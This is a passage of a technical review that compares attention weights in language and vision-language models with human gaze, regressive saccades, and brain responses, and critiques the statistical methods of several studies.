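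To test whether human-like attention picks out the words most useful for a task, Brandl and colleagues fed words to a trained BERT classifier in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. The small convolutional network's scores picked out more useful words than any transformer's attention flow did, although they agreed poorly with human gaze. Ordering words by human reading time worked well for relation extraction, behind only the small networks trained on the task. For sentiment, it worked no better than using the E-Z Reader.

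Human gaze can also be useful in training models. In *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) modelled language and gaze together, using simulated gaze from the E-Z Reader. Brandl and colleagues describe the results on paraphrasing and shortening sentences as competitive. This is evidence that gaze contains information a model can use, but not that a model performs better because its attention happens to resemble gaze.

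### Differences between readers

Averaging over participants hides how much agreement depends on the reader. In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) therefore compared attention with individual readers of 13 languages. The participants read short encyclopaedia-style texts in their native language, and almost all groups also read English texts. The researchers used first-layer attention, averaged over heads, from three multilingual models. They also tried attention flow, which gave similar correlations but required much more computation.

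With mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, the average correlation ranged from 0.27 for native readers of English to 0.57 for native readers of Greek. XLM-R scored higher in every language (0.37 to 0.66) and mT5 lower (0.11 to 0.45), but all three models had their lowest correlation for English and their highest for Greek. When the non-native groups read English, their correlations with mBERT were all between 0.30 and 0.34. The Greek participants' correlation, for example, fell from 0.57 in Greek to 0.33 in English. Most of the variation between languages therefore seems to come from the languages, the texts or the models' handling of them, rather than from lasting differences between groups of people.

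People who skipped a larger share of words agreed less with mBERT. The correlation was −0.41 across participants reading their native language and −0.34 across those reading English as a second language. Longer reading times correlated with slightly higher agreement (0.19 and 0.32). People with larger English vocabularies agreed less with the model when reading English as a second language (−0.42). Brandl and Hollenstein think this is because skilled readers skip more words.

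Skipped words tie in the ranking because they all have a fixation time of zero, but these ties explain little of the low scores. Even if a reader skipped half the words, an ideal set of attention weights could still score about 0.94. A more likely reason is that one fast reader's fixations are a noisy record of what matters in a sentence. Noise also helps explain why the English score here is 0.27 while BERT reached 0.62 with reading times averaged over 12 people, though the models and texts also differed.

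Attention weights agree less with the gaze of more proficient readers, probably because fluent readers take in many words without looking directly at them, while careful learners spend time on most words, roughly in line with their length and rarity. This suggests that agreement with gaze doesn't measure understanding, since we would expect such a measure to be highest for the most proficient readers. A study can also get a higher score by recruiting slower readers, without changing the model.

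### Predicting where readers look back

A regressive saccade, a jump of the eyes back to earlier text, connects two words, as an attention weight does, whereas a fixation time belongs to one. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, tried to predict these jumps from attention. They used recordings of 52 native and 56 non-native readers of English, who read five science articles one sentence at a time in a brain scanner. The model also received one sentence at a time. As in the study by Wu and colleagues, each row of the regression is a word paired with an earlier word in the same sentence, each column is one head's attention weight for that pair, and the target is the number of jumps back between the two words. Unlike that study, Gao, Huang and colleagues used ordinary linear regression, without the ridge penalty.

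Suppose a layer has two heads, and "repaired" gives "brother" a weight of 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. If the regression has coefficients of 2 and −3 for these heads and no constant, it predicts 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 jumps from "repaired" back to "brother". The second head helps the prediction even though it attends to words that this reader doesn't return to.

Gao and colleagues averaged the $R^2$ over readers and took each model's best layer. They then divided by the $R^2$ obtained when the average of a group of readers predicts each individual in it:

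$$\text{score}=\frac{R^2_{\text{model}}}{R^2_{\text{inter}}}$$

The table shows results for GPT-2 Large and Meta's LLaMA models. For comparison, the last row shows how well three fixed patterns predict the jumps: attention to the first word, the previous word and the current word. That row was calculated from other numbers in the same paper.

| Predictor | Heads per layer | Native readers (%) | Non-native readers (%) |
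|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 20 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 53.0 | 62.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA 30B | 52 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 64.1 | 70.1 |
| Three fixed patterns | none | 30 | 36 |

GPT-2 barely beats the three fixed patterns, which don't depend on what any word means. LLaMA beats them by a wide margin, so its attention contains more information about where readers look back. The percentages are relative to low ceilings, since the group average explained only 15.6% of the variance in a native reader's jumps and 24.6% in a non-native reader's. LLaMA 65B therefore explained about 10% of the variance for native readers and 17% for non-native readers.

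Every model scored higher with non-native readers, whose eye movements were more regular and easier to predict in general. Their jumps followed the three fixed patterns more closely, and they agreed more with one another. Gao and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the models' perception of language is not ideal, but given this regularity, we can't infer from the scores that LLaMA understands English as a learner does.

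### Model size

Gao and colleagues found that the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.989 for native readers. They extrapolated to 89% at 100 billion parameters, but this looks like an error, since a straight line through their five scores gives about 70%.

Larger models also have more attention heads, which gives the regression more predictors. The logarithm of the number of heads per layer correlates with the native-reader score at 0.97, nearly as strongly as model size does. Both studies by Gao's group also report each model's best layer, which is chosen from 32 layers in LLaMA 7B and 80 in LLaMA 65B.

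Adding columns to a regression improves its fit even if they contain only noise. Samuel Nastase demonstrated this with random numbers while reviewing drafts of the group's next paper. In *Increasing large language models' alignment with language processing in the human brain*, the published file of those reviews, he explains that a ridge penalty hardly helps if researchers score the regression on the same data they fitted it to. Gao and colleagues describe no held-out test in the 2023 paper, so its scores probably have this problem.

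The size of the inflation is easy to estimate. If $p$ random columns have no relation to the target, a regression on $n$ rows has an expected $R^2$ of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}$$

With about 7,400 word pairs, 20 columns of pure noise would give 0.003 and 64 would give 0.009. Divided by the ceiling for native readers, these are about 2 and 6 percentage points, so noise would account for only 4 of the 29 points between GPT-2 and LLaMA 65B. A bigger worry is that additional heads supply more patterns based on position or word length, which could improve predictions even on new sentences without involving meaning.

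Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) dealt with some of these problems in the later paper, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. They studied 51 of the native readers, fitting the regression on 133 sentences and testing it on the other 15. Agreement still rose from LLaMA 7B to 65B. Control models of matching sizes showed no significant differences, which is some evidence that the number of columns doesn't explain the trend. But the four versions of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, didn't differ significantly either. GPT-2 and LLaMA also learned from very different amounts of text, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to size alone.

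The researchers ran the same regression on fMRI responses from 50 readers. LLaMA 7B predicted the responses better than GPT-2 Large in clusters covering 1,133 points on the surface of the left hemisphere and 517 on the right. LLaMA 13B improved on 7B in clusters of 1,096 and 622 points. The comparison of 13B with 30B produced only one small cluster, of 69 points, which just missed significance (p = 0.051), but the difference between 30B and 65B was again clear. In a separate dataset of people listening to a Chinese audiobook, LLaMA 3 70B did better than LLaMA 3 8B.

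One possible explanation is that larger models predict text better, and that better prediction requires attention more like a reader's. In the 2023 study, prediction error correlated with the native-reader score at −0.875 across nine models. That correlation depends largely on GPT-2, and weakens to −0.58 without it. GPT-2's error also isn't strictly comparable with the others' because it splits words into tokens differently. In the supplement to the 2025 study, LLaMA 7B and 13B have almost the same average error on the articles, 4.876 and 4.873, but they differed in how well they predicted brain responses, so better next-word prediction on these texts can't explain that difference.

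### Instruction tuning

Companies usually train a language model further so that it follows instructions. Researchers can test how this step affects attention by comparing LLaMA with two tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. This comparison is cleaner than the one between model sizes, because a tuned model has the same number of heads and layers as its base model.

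In the 2023 study, tuning slightly lowered the native-reader score. At 7B, the score fell from 53.0% for LLaMA to 52.5% for Alpaca and 51.9% for Vicuna. At 13B, it fell from 55.7% to 55.1% and 54.3%. Gao and colleagues called this a small but significant harm, based on significance tests of each layer. At 13B, Alpaca's match with native readers was significantly lower than LLaMA's in 16 layers and higher in 4. At 7B, it was lower in 4 and higher in 3, which is close to no effect.

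The 2025 study found no difference between base and tuned models of the same size in predicting either eye movements or brain responses. Participants answered questions after each article, so they may have begun to read for the questions as the session went on. Gao and colleagues checked whether tuned models became better predictors over the session and found that they did not.

This result is less surprising given that tuning barely changed attention on ordinary sentences, except in Vicuna 13B. Two models with nearly the same attention weights will predict eye movements about equally well. Putting "Please translate this sentence into German:" in front of a sentence changed the weights within it much more in the tuned models than in the base models. The human readers received no such instruction, so we can't judge from their eye-movement recordings whether this change was human-like.

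Comparing Alpaca with LLaMA also tests the link with next-word prediction. Alpaca 7B was clearly worse than LLaMA 7B at predicting the next word in the articles (average error 5.378 versus 4.876), but its attention predicted readers' eye movements equally well.

Studies of brain responses do not all agree about tuning. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) compared 17 tuned models with 8 base models and reports better agreement after tuning. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) also favours tuned models, but it predicted brain responses from the models' internal vectors, not from attention weights. This could explain the conflict, because tuning might change the content that the model stores at each word while leaving the weights between words largely unchanged. The 2025 results were mixed when people answered questions about the audiobook. The base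 model did better at 8 billion parameters (0.219 against 0.211), and the tuned model did better at 70 billion (0.259 against 0.243).

### What attention adds to simpler predictors

Suppose a reader of a five-word sentence makes four jumps back, three of them to the previous word. Four of the sentence's ten word pairs are neighbours. A rule that uses only whether two words are neighbours would explain 34% of the variance in this reader's jumps. A head that always attends to the previous word follows this rule, so the regression would give it a large coefficient. This would show that both the head and the reader often go back one word, but not whether they do so for the same reason.

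Gao and colleagues tried to remove such patterns by subtracting them from the attention weights before the regression, on the grounds that human eye movements don't show similar patterns. But in the 2023 study, on the same recordings, the three fixed patterns explained 4.7% of the variance in native readers' jumps, almost a third of what the group average could explain. Subtraction may also fail to remove a pattern. If the same pattern of zeros and ones is subtracted from every head's column, the regression can still use that pattern, because every column now contains it. It is safer to enter the pattern as a separate predictor and measure how much more variance the heads explain.

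Word length and frequency need the same treatment, since a long or rare word can both attract attention weight and draw a reader back. A strong predictor of reading times, moreover, is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2 P(w\mid \text{earlier words})$$

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Researchers calculate surprisal from a language model's output, so they don't need the attention weights. A reviewer of *Increasing large language models' alignment with language processing in the human brain* asked why the study used attention when most comparable work uses surprisal or the model's internal vectors.

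The effect of model size is also reversed for surprisal. The reviewers cite Oh and Schuler (2023), who found that surprisal from larger transformers fits reading times less well, and Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024), who found no benefit from instruction tuning. Larger models may fit less well because they are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they assign high probability to words that still slow people down.

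These findings don't directly contradict the results for attention, because reading time and jumps back are different measures. A larger model can be better at predicting where readers return but worse at predicting how long they stay, so it is too broad to say that larger models read more like people. The two comparisons also involve different amounts of fitting. Surprisal provides one number for each word, while a layer of LLaMA 65B provides 64 numbers for each pair of words, which the regression combines using fitted weights.

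A fair test would first fit a regression on the distance between the words and their positions, lengths, frequencies and surprisal. It would then add the attention weights and measure the improvement on articles not used in the fitting. Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison in the main results of either study. They compare language models with each other, so their scores don't show how much attention explains beyond these simpler predictors.

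Wu and colleagues came closer to such a test by holding out whole articles, though they were mainly comparing matched text-only and vision-language models. As a control, they replaced the attention weights with predictors made from the models' hidden vectors, converted to the same word pairs, and again found the differences between models in predicting eye movements. So the information that predicts where readers look back is not specific to attention weights, and a high score doesn't show that the resemblance between a model and a reader lies in the weights.

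## Attention over images and human gaze

When people see a scene with a cake in it and hear "The man will eat", they tend to look at the cake before anyone mentions it. Experiments of this kind, known as the visual world paradigm, have shown that language guides the eyes towards whatever is likely to be mentioned next. A VLM could do something similar with the attention weights its text tokens put on image patches. Researchers have found moderate agreement between these weights and human gaze, and some evidence that language shifts both. However, VLMs' answers can predict gaze better than their attention weights do.

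### Early comparisons

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a question about a blurred image and let them sharpen the regions they needed to answer it. People chose deliberately which regions to sharpen, so maps of those regions are closer to rationales than to gaze. Das and colleagues used rank correlation to compare these maps with the attention maps of question-answering models, and concluded that the models did not seem to attend to the same regions as people.

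*VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) added a dataset of recorded gaze for the same kind of task. Christian and colleagues list both papers among studies that found a poor match between model and human attention. They also cite *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019), where a captioning model's attention matched human attention less closely than the output of a saliency model, which predicts gaze from visual features such as contrast and colour, without any language.

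### Adding video to word prediction

Kewenig and colleagues ran a study with 600 people and 100 six-second clips from two films, *The Prestige* and *The Usual Suspects*. One group of 200 watched the clips with sound, another only heard them, and a third watched them without sound. Each trial began with a word, followed by the clip that led up to it in the film. Participants then rated how relevant the clip was for predicting the word. Webcams tracked the eyes of the two groups that watched.

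The researchers gave three models the dialogue alone and then the dialogue with frames from the video. The table shows how well the models' scores correlated with average human ratings. We calculated most of these correlations from the published percentages of the human ceiling.

| Model | Dialogue only | Dialogue and video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
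| LLaMA 7B with an image adapter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Kewenig and colleagues give the average gain as about 0.18, although the gains for these three models average 0.15. FLAVA provides the cleanest comparison because the same trained weights handle both kinds of input. LLaMA's adapter also learned from a large set of instructions, so even its small gain may not come from the images. The researchers apparently compared the dialogue-only scores with a different group's ratings, from people who only heard the clips, so part of each gain could come from differences between the two groups' ratings.

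They also report that images reduced the models' uncertainty about the words by 0.26 bits in FLAVA and 0.17 bits in LLaMA. For each sentence, though, they used whichever of 15 frames reduced uncertainty most and counted any increase as zero. This procedure would show a reduction even if the frames changed the model's uncertainty at random.

FLAVA has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than LLaMA 7B, yet it agreed best with people. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that size matters less than how a model learns to combine images with text. FLAVA learned from both together, while LLaMA and GPT-4 started from language. Their conclusion is a reasonable guess, but the three models differ in size, data and design, so comparing them can't separate these causes. The models were also scored differently. GPT-4 answered a prompt much like the participants' instructions, while the scores for FLAVA and LLaMA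 came from next-word probabilities.

### Replacing CLIP's attention

Kewenig and colleagues tested whether attention itself matters by comparing versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. Some versions encode images with a vision transformer, and others use a ResNet, a convolutional network that applies small filters to local areas of the image. Across three versions of each, correlations with human ratings averaged 0.217 for the transformers and 0.150 for the ResNets. The gap was wider for the most predictable words, where the best transformer reached 0.396 and the best ResNet 0.238.

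Transformers and ResNets differ in more than attention, so the researchers also changed the attention in one of the transformers. In all 12 layers of its image encoder, they either gave every patch the same weight or moved the learned weights to random patches. With the original attention, higher CLIP scores went with higher human ratings (a slope of 0.063 in standardised units). Each replacement lowered the slope by 0.196, to about −0.13, so higher scores went with lower ratings.

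From this, Kewenig and colleagues infer that agreement with people depends on the specific attention patterns CLIP learned. The experiment supports this only weakly. CLIP's other weights were trained together with its attention, so changing every layer at once would probably ruin the model for almost any task. We would expect a ruined model to agree less with people whether or not its original attention resembled theirs. A stronger test would check how well the altered CLIP still recognises objects, and compare removing human-like weights with removing the same number of other weights.

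The reversal is also odd, because a model that can no longer process images should have a slope near zero. Making the weights uniform and shuffling them are quite different interventions, yet their published effects are identical to three decimal places. Perhaps the image hardly influenced the score in either case, and the score mostly reflected a fixed preference for some words over others that happened to correlate negatively with the human ratings.

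### Gaze during the film clips

The study's third comparison is between model attention and human gaze. CLIP's image encoder doesn't receive the text, so language can influence its attention only through training. BLIP, a captioning model, has both an image encoder and cross-attention from its text to the image. Kewenig and colleagues split every clip into 15 segments of 400 milliseconds, averaged each model's attention weights over heads, and correlated the resulting map with each participant's gaze.

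BLIP's cross-attention correlated with gaze at 0.27 and CLIP's attention at 0.233. The attention in BLIP's image encoder reached only 0.142, but the researchers compared it with people who watched without sound, whose gaze also agreed less with one another. Relative to the square-root ceilings from earlier, BLIP reaches 48% with text and 31% without. Text therefore seems to bring BLIP's attention closer to human gaze, although the two results also come from different layers of the model.

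BLIP's cross-attention scored highest even on information gain, which corrects for centre bias, so centre bias doesn't fully explain its advantage. It scored 0.89, compared with 0.67 for CLIP and 0.51 for BLIP's image encoder. Centre bias would help BLIP on most other measures, because when a map disagreed with gaze, people and BLIP's cross-attention tended towards the centre while CLIP tended towards the edges.

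Agreement between model attention and human gaze depended on what the clip showed. In one example, the correlation was positive while the picture contained something relevant to the word and fell to −0.16 when it didn't. CLIP matched gaze best when the useful information was a concrete object, while BLIP's cross-attention matched it best when the useful information was the setting, actions, people or displayed emotions. Kewenig and colleagues call their explanation for this difference speculative.

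Several choices affect how much we can conclude from these correlations. The researchers kept roughly the top 15% of the models' attention values and then blurred both sets of maps. They chose the amount of blur that best separated human maps from randomly rearranged ones, so they did not tune it to favour a model. But they report results for only that amount, and Christian and colleagues found that blur alone can change a score by up to 14 percentage points.

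The reported results are for each model's best layer, the ninth for BLIP and the tenth for CLIP. With 1,500 segments, choosing the best of 12 layers probably raises the results only slightly by chance, but 0.27 describes one layer of BLIP, not its attention in general.

The difference of 0.037 between BLIP and CLIP is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. BLIP learned to write captions, while CLIP learned to match images with texts. BLIP's map has 24 by 24 cells, but the main version of CLIP in the study divides an image into only 7 by 7. The researchers also used CLIP to caption the frames when selecting clips. They took half of the clips from those whose captions were closest in meaning to the target word and half from those whose captions were furthest away. In the first half, CLIP had therefore already detected something relevant to the word.

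Kewenig and colleagues describe BLIP's cross-attention as tracking "anticipatory human fixations", but participants had read the word before the clip began. Someone who has just read "departure" and then looks at a suitcase may be searching for anything connected with departures, rather than predicting a word they haven't heard. BLIP received the dialogue and had to predict the word. The match therefore doesn't show that people and the model were doing the same thing, though a match in a standard visual world experiment might.

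### Four captioning models with the same training

Christian and colleagues avoided many of these problems by training their own models. They combined two image encoders (CNN and ViT) with two text-generating decoders (LSTM and transformer), then trained all four models to caption photographs, using the same set of about 414,000 image-caption pairs. They trained the models further on 3,299 captions describing what a person in the picture was paying attention to.

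The study tested the models on 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. Of the 49 participants, 22 described the whole scene and 27 did the social task. A laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second, far more precisely than a webcam can.

| Map | Share of pairwise human ceiling (%) | Patches covered (of 196) | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
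| People | 100 | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| CNN and LSTM | 89 | 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81–83 | 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN and transformer | 60–74 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| ViT and transformer | 47–57 | 121–148 | 0.35 |

The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in agreement with human gaze, and the choice of encoder for 9%. LSTM decoders matched human gaze better than transformer decoders with either encoder, in both tasks and on five further measures. They did so even though the comparison favored the transformers, which had 32 attention heads each, while an LSTM decoder has only one attention map. For each transformer, the researchers used the head that best matched human gaze and checked that choice on held-out images.

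But the LSTM maps are nearly flat. To count the patches that a map covers, Christian and colleagues first calculate its normalised entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attention on patch $i$, and then take $196^H$. Equal attention to all patches gives 196, and attention to a single patch gives 1. Their main measure of agreement, Spearman correlation, takes no account of this spread because it uses only the order of the patches. An invented example with four patches shows how a nearly flat map can win.

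| Map | Shares on patches 1 to 4 | Rank correlation with people | Patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | | 2.3 |
| Flat map | 0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Sharp map | 0.15, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The flat map ranks the patches in exactly the same order as humans do, so it gets a perfect correlation, although it gives them nearly equal weights. In the real LSTM maps, an entropy of about 0.999 implies that a patch's weight typically differs from an equal share by only about a tenth. These maps average over all the words of a caption, so the map for a single word may be sharper. Even so, a decoder that draws almost equally on every patch selects very little, so "89% of the ceiling" could easily mislead readers.

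Christian and colleagues suggest another reason why flat maps might do well. People exploring a picture also look at places that are left out of the description, and a map with some attention almost everywhere can account for these looks. The centre of the picture also matters, because the LSTM maps followed the centre prior more closely than the transformer maps did. After correcting for the centre, the LSTM decoders still scored higher in all four comparisons, but one of the differences was no longer significant.

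The last column of the first table compares each model's maps for the two tasks. The transformers changed their attention between tasks far more than people did, while the LSTM models came much closer to the human correlation of 0.66. That correlation comes from comparing two separate groups of people, so noise has probably lowered it, which further favors the LSTM models. The researchers nevertheless take the transformers' low correlations as a strength, because human attention also shifts with the task.

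This comparison also provides little evidence about whether a verbal instruction directs attention, because the models did not receive instructions for the two tasks. Christian and colleagues compared versions of each model from before and after the social training, so the change in attention came from further training.

### What this means for the claim about transformers

Kewenig and colleagues argue that attention, and transformer attention in particular, drives models' agreement with people. But in the captioning experiment, the model that best matched human gaze had no transformer and paired a convolutional encoder with an LSTM. The convolutional encoders also beat the vision transformers by 6 to 17 percentage points, the opposite of the result with CLIP.

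The two findings are less contradictory than they appear, because Kewenig and colleagues measured CLIP's agreement with relevance ratings, while Christian and colleagues measured agreement with gaze. All four captioning models have attention in their decoders, since the LSTM decoder uses additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation. The captioning experiment therefore compares two forms of attention and can't show whether attention is better than none. It does count against any general claim that transformer attention is more human-like. Because the four models had the same training data, it is also better evidence about the effect of model design than a comparison of BLIP with CLIP.

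Size and depth could explain some of the difference between the transformer and LSTM decoders. The transformer decoders have four layers and about 27 million parameters, while the LSTM decoders have one layer and between 14 and 21 million.

The two studies agree on model size. The CNN with an LSTM, which has about 63 million parameters, matched gaze about as well overall as Molmo, a VLM with seven billion. But Molmo matched gaze clearly better when the centre was excluded.

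### Attention maps and brain responses

Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people viewing thousands of photographs. For about 1,000 images, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the response at each point of the visual cortex from the 196 attention weights, and tested it on held-out images.

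The attention maps predicted the parietal cortex worst of all the regions. The researchers had expected the best predictions there, because the parietal cortex helps determine which parts of a scene deserve attention, and an attention map contains that kind of information. The maps did better in early visual cortex and in the ventral and lateral regions, which respond to objects, faces and bodies. One explanation is that the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre, so they had little reason to decide where to look next.

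Outside early visual cortex, the trained models' maps predicted responses better than maps of edges or brightness did, so they contain some information about the picture beyond its simplest features. This is stronger evidence that the maps reflect the picture's content than the gaze scores alone, because a preference for the centre is the same for every picture and can't predict how responses differ between pictures.

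Different parts of the model mattered for matching gaze and for predicting brain responses. The LSTM decoder had a large advantage in matching gaze, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect on predicting brain responses (p = 0.86). The encoder had a clear effect, with the CNN predicting them better than the ViT. With a CNN encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain responses better than the LSTM, and with a ViT encoder, the LSTM did better.

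Two large VLMs show a similar split. In the social task, Molmo's attention accounted for 13.5% of the explainable variance in early visual cortex and 6.1% in parietal cortex, while Qwen3.5's accounted for 4.1% in early visual cortex and 14.3% in lateral cortex. Christian and colleagues suspect that Molmo's attention maps follow edges while Qwen3.5's follow people and objects. Molmo's attention matched human gaze better than Qwen3.5's, but if this is right, it reflected meaning less.

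### Searching for something that isn't there

Researchers can test whether language directs a model's attention as it directs ours by keeping the picture the same and changing only the instruction. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with 4,887 photographs and two open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B. Neither model was trained to predict gaze for this study. Zhang used one prompt to ask the model to search for an object, such as a bottle, and another to ask it to look at the picture to prepare for a memory test. The models answered with the coordinates of places they would examine. Zhang collected 20 answers for each picture and prompt, and turned the first five points of each answer into a map.

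The human data came from two existing datasets. Ten people had searched the pictures for the same objects, and another ten had viewed the pictures freely before a memory test.

The target was present in 2,474 of the pictures. People searching for a visible stop sign look at it, and a model that can locate stop signs will point to it, so high agreement on these pictures shows only that both can find the object. The other 2,413 pictures did not contain the target. To match people there, a model has to pick places where the object might plausibly be, such as a table for a bottle, and this requires knowledge of how scenes are usually arranged. These pictures were also chosen to suit the missing object, for instance a kitchen without a sink, so searchers couldn't rule it out from the type of scene.

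Zhang made a second set of maps from the models' attention weights to the image, using the weights from the target word in the prompt for the search task and from the word "remember" for the memory task. The table gives the average correlation between model and human maps. A "search map" comes from the search prompt and a "memory map" from the memory prompt.

| Model and source of the map | Target | Search map, human search | Memory map, human search | Memory map, human free viewing | Search map, human free viewing |
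|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named points | present | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, named points | present | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, named points | absent | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, named points | absent | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, attention weights | present | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, attention weights | present | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
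| Qwen, attention weights | absent | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, attention weights | absent | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

In every row, the search map agreed better with human search than with free viewing, while the memory map agreed better with free viewing. So the instruction moved the models' maps in the same direction as people's gaze. Zhang also subtracted the memory map from the search map for each picture, and did the same with the human maps. Even without a target, the two differences were positively correlated in 92% of pictures for Qwen's points and 87% for Gemma's.

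The points Qwen named compare well with the predictions of specialised models. On the same dataset, a network trained on these human fixations reached 0.68 for search with the target present, 0.54 for search with it absent and 0.59 for free viewing. Qwen did slightly better than this network when the target was present and worse in the other two cases. DeepGaze II, a saliency model trained on other fixation data, reached 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, in the same order.

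Still, the search instruction had a smaller effect than the 0.45 correlation suggests. When the target was absent, Qwen's memory map already correlated with human search at 0.35, because people look at some places whatever they're doing, so the search instruction added 0.10. The prompt also told the models to list every location they would examine if they couldn't see the target. Their points are answers to a question about where to look, and a model could answer it from general knowledge about bottles and tables.

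When the target was absent, the attention weights agreed less with people in every case where model and person had the same goal. For search, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.21 in Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.15 in Gemma. Qwen's attention from the word "remember" predicted human search better (0.29) than its attention from the target word did (0.21). The evidence that Qwen's weights shift towards where people search is therefore weak when the target is absent, which is the hardest and most informative case.

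Zhang had also done a lot to help these weights match human gaze. Zhang used 54 separate pictures to choose the layers that best matched human fixations, subtracted the attention that came from the rest of the prompt, gave more influence to heads that focused on few places, and removed two corners of the image that acted as attention sinks. For the memory task, no broad group of layers matched human gaze, so Zhang used a single layer in each model.

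It isn't clear why the points do better. A map from 20 answers is bound to be more stable than one from a single pass over the prompt. Qwen also reasons at length before answering, and the researcher took the weights before that reasoning began. But the gap was just as large for Gemma, which gave short answers without such reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The information that produces the answer may also reach the output through value vectors and intermediate positions, which the weights from one word to the image don't capture.

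### The path of the eyes and the difficulty of the search

The models' points may match the locations of human fixations but not their order. Zhang compared the order of Qwen's and Gemma's points with that of human fixations in the pictures without a target. For search, the agreement was close to what randomly shuffled points would give, but it was better for free viewing. In Qwen's output, the conclusion that the target was absent often came before the list of places where it might have been, whereas people have to look in those places to find out. People also started near the centre in both tasks, but the models had a bias towards the centre only when preparing for the memory test.

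Models built to predict gaze can also reach the right object without following the path people's eyes take. In a photograph of an infant from *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), people mostly scanned up and down over the child. The paths predicted by three other gaze models eventually reached the child too, but explored the picture in a way that the viewers did not. *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, which adapts a VLM to predict fixations one after another, produced paths much more like the human ones. A single photograph can't show how common such mismatches are. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* also predicted gaze during searches for objects missing from its training about as well as during searches for familiar ones, with an information gain of around 3.0 to 3.3 bits. This suggests that a VLM's knowledge of objects is useful for predicting gaze, at least after training on gaze.

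Other researchers compare how hard visual searches are for people and for models. Psychologists distinguish feature search, where one property sets the target apart, from conjunction search, where only a combination of properties does. A yellow square among blue squares seems to pop out no matter how many blue squares there are. It takes longer to find among yellow circles and blue squares, and the time grows with the number of items.

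Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave such displays of 4 to 256 items to 1,250 people and three small models from Google. Across 18 types of display, human and model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82. Colour was easy and combinations were hard for both. The agreement need not come from similar attention, because any system that has to tell the items apart might make more errors on the same displays.

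People and the models made different kinds of errors. People took longer and were more accurate when the target was absent. The models, which answered in a single step, tended to give the same answer when a display was difficult. In the hardest three-dimensional displays, they missed up to 79% of the targets but were almost always right when there was none, so they were mostly answering "absent". In another condition, they tended to answer "present".

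In a further comparison, people and models searched 128 items for a single yellow square. In one version, the other items were yellow circles and blue squares. In the second, blue circles replaced some of these, which cut the number of yellow items from 65 to 43. The second version was easier for people, probably because they ignored everything blue, but harder for the models, which suggests that the models did not use colour to narrow the search. The researchers tested only small models from one company, with reasoning switched off or unavailable, so larger models may well behave differently.

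Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested current reasoning models, using the number of reasoning tokens as a substitute for response time. As the number of items grew, the count stayed flat for feature search and rose for conjunction search, as human response times do. The strongest models stayed accurate on the harder displays, while mid-tier models fell to chance. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues note that Wick also found a reversal between target-present and target-absent trials like the one in their own models. Both studies compared the results of searches without measuring gaze or attention weights, so they can't show where a model attended while it searched.

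### Predicting gaze from descriptions

A VLM can also produce a map of meaning without attention weights. In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) removed one object at a time from a photograph and had a VLM describe each altered picture. An object counts as important if removing it changes the description a lot. If the description is still "two people arguing in a kitchen" after a cup is removed, the cup gets a low score. This measure is closer than gaze or attention weights to what most people mean by the meaningful part of a picture, and the researchers fitted nothing to human data.

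They made the same kind of map from human descriptions of the altered pictures. Across 307 photographs, the better version of their method picked the same most important object as people in 63% of cases. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. DeepGaze IIE, which was trained on human fixations, picked the same object as people in 46%.

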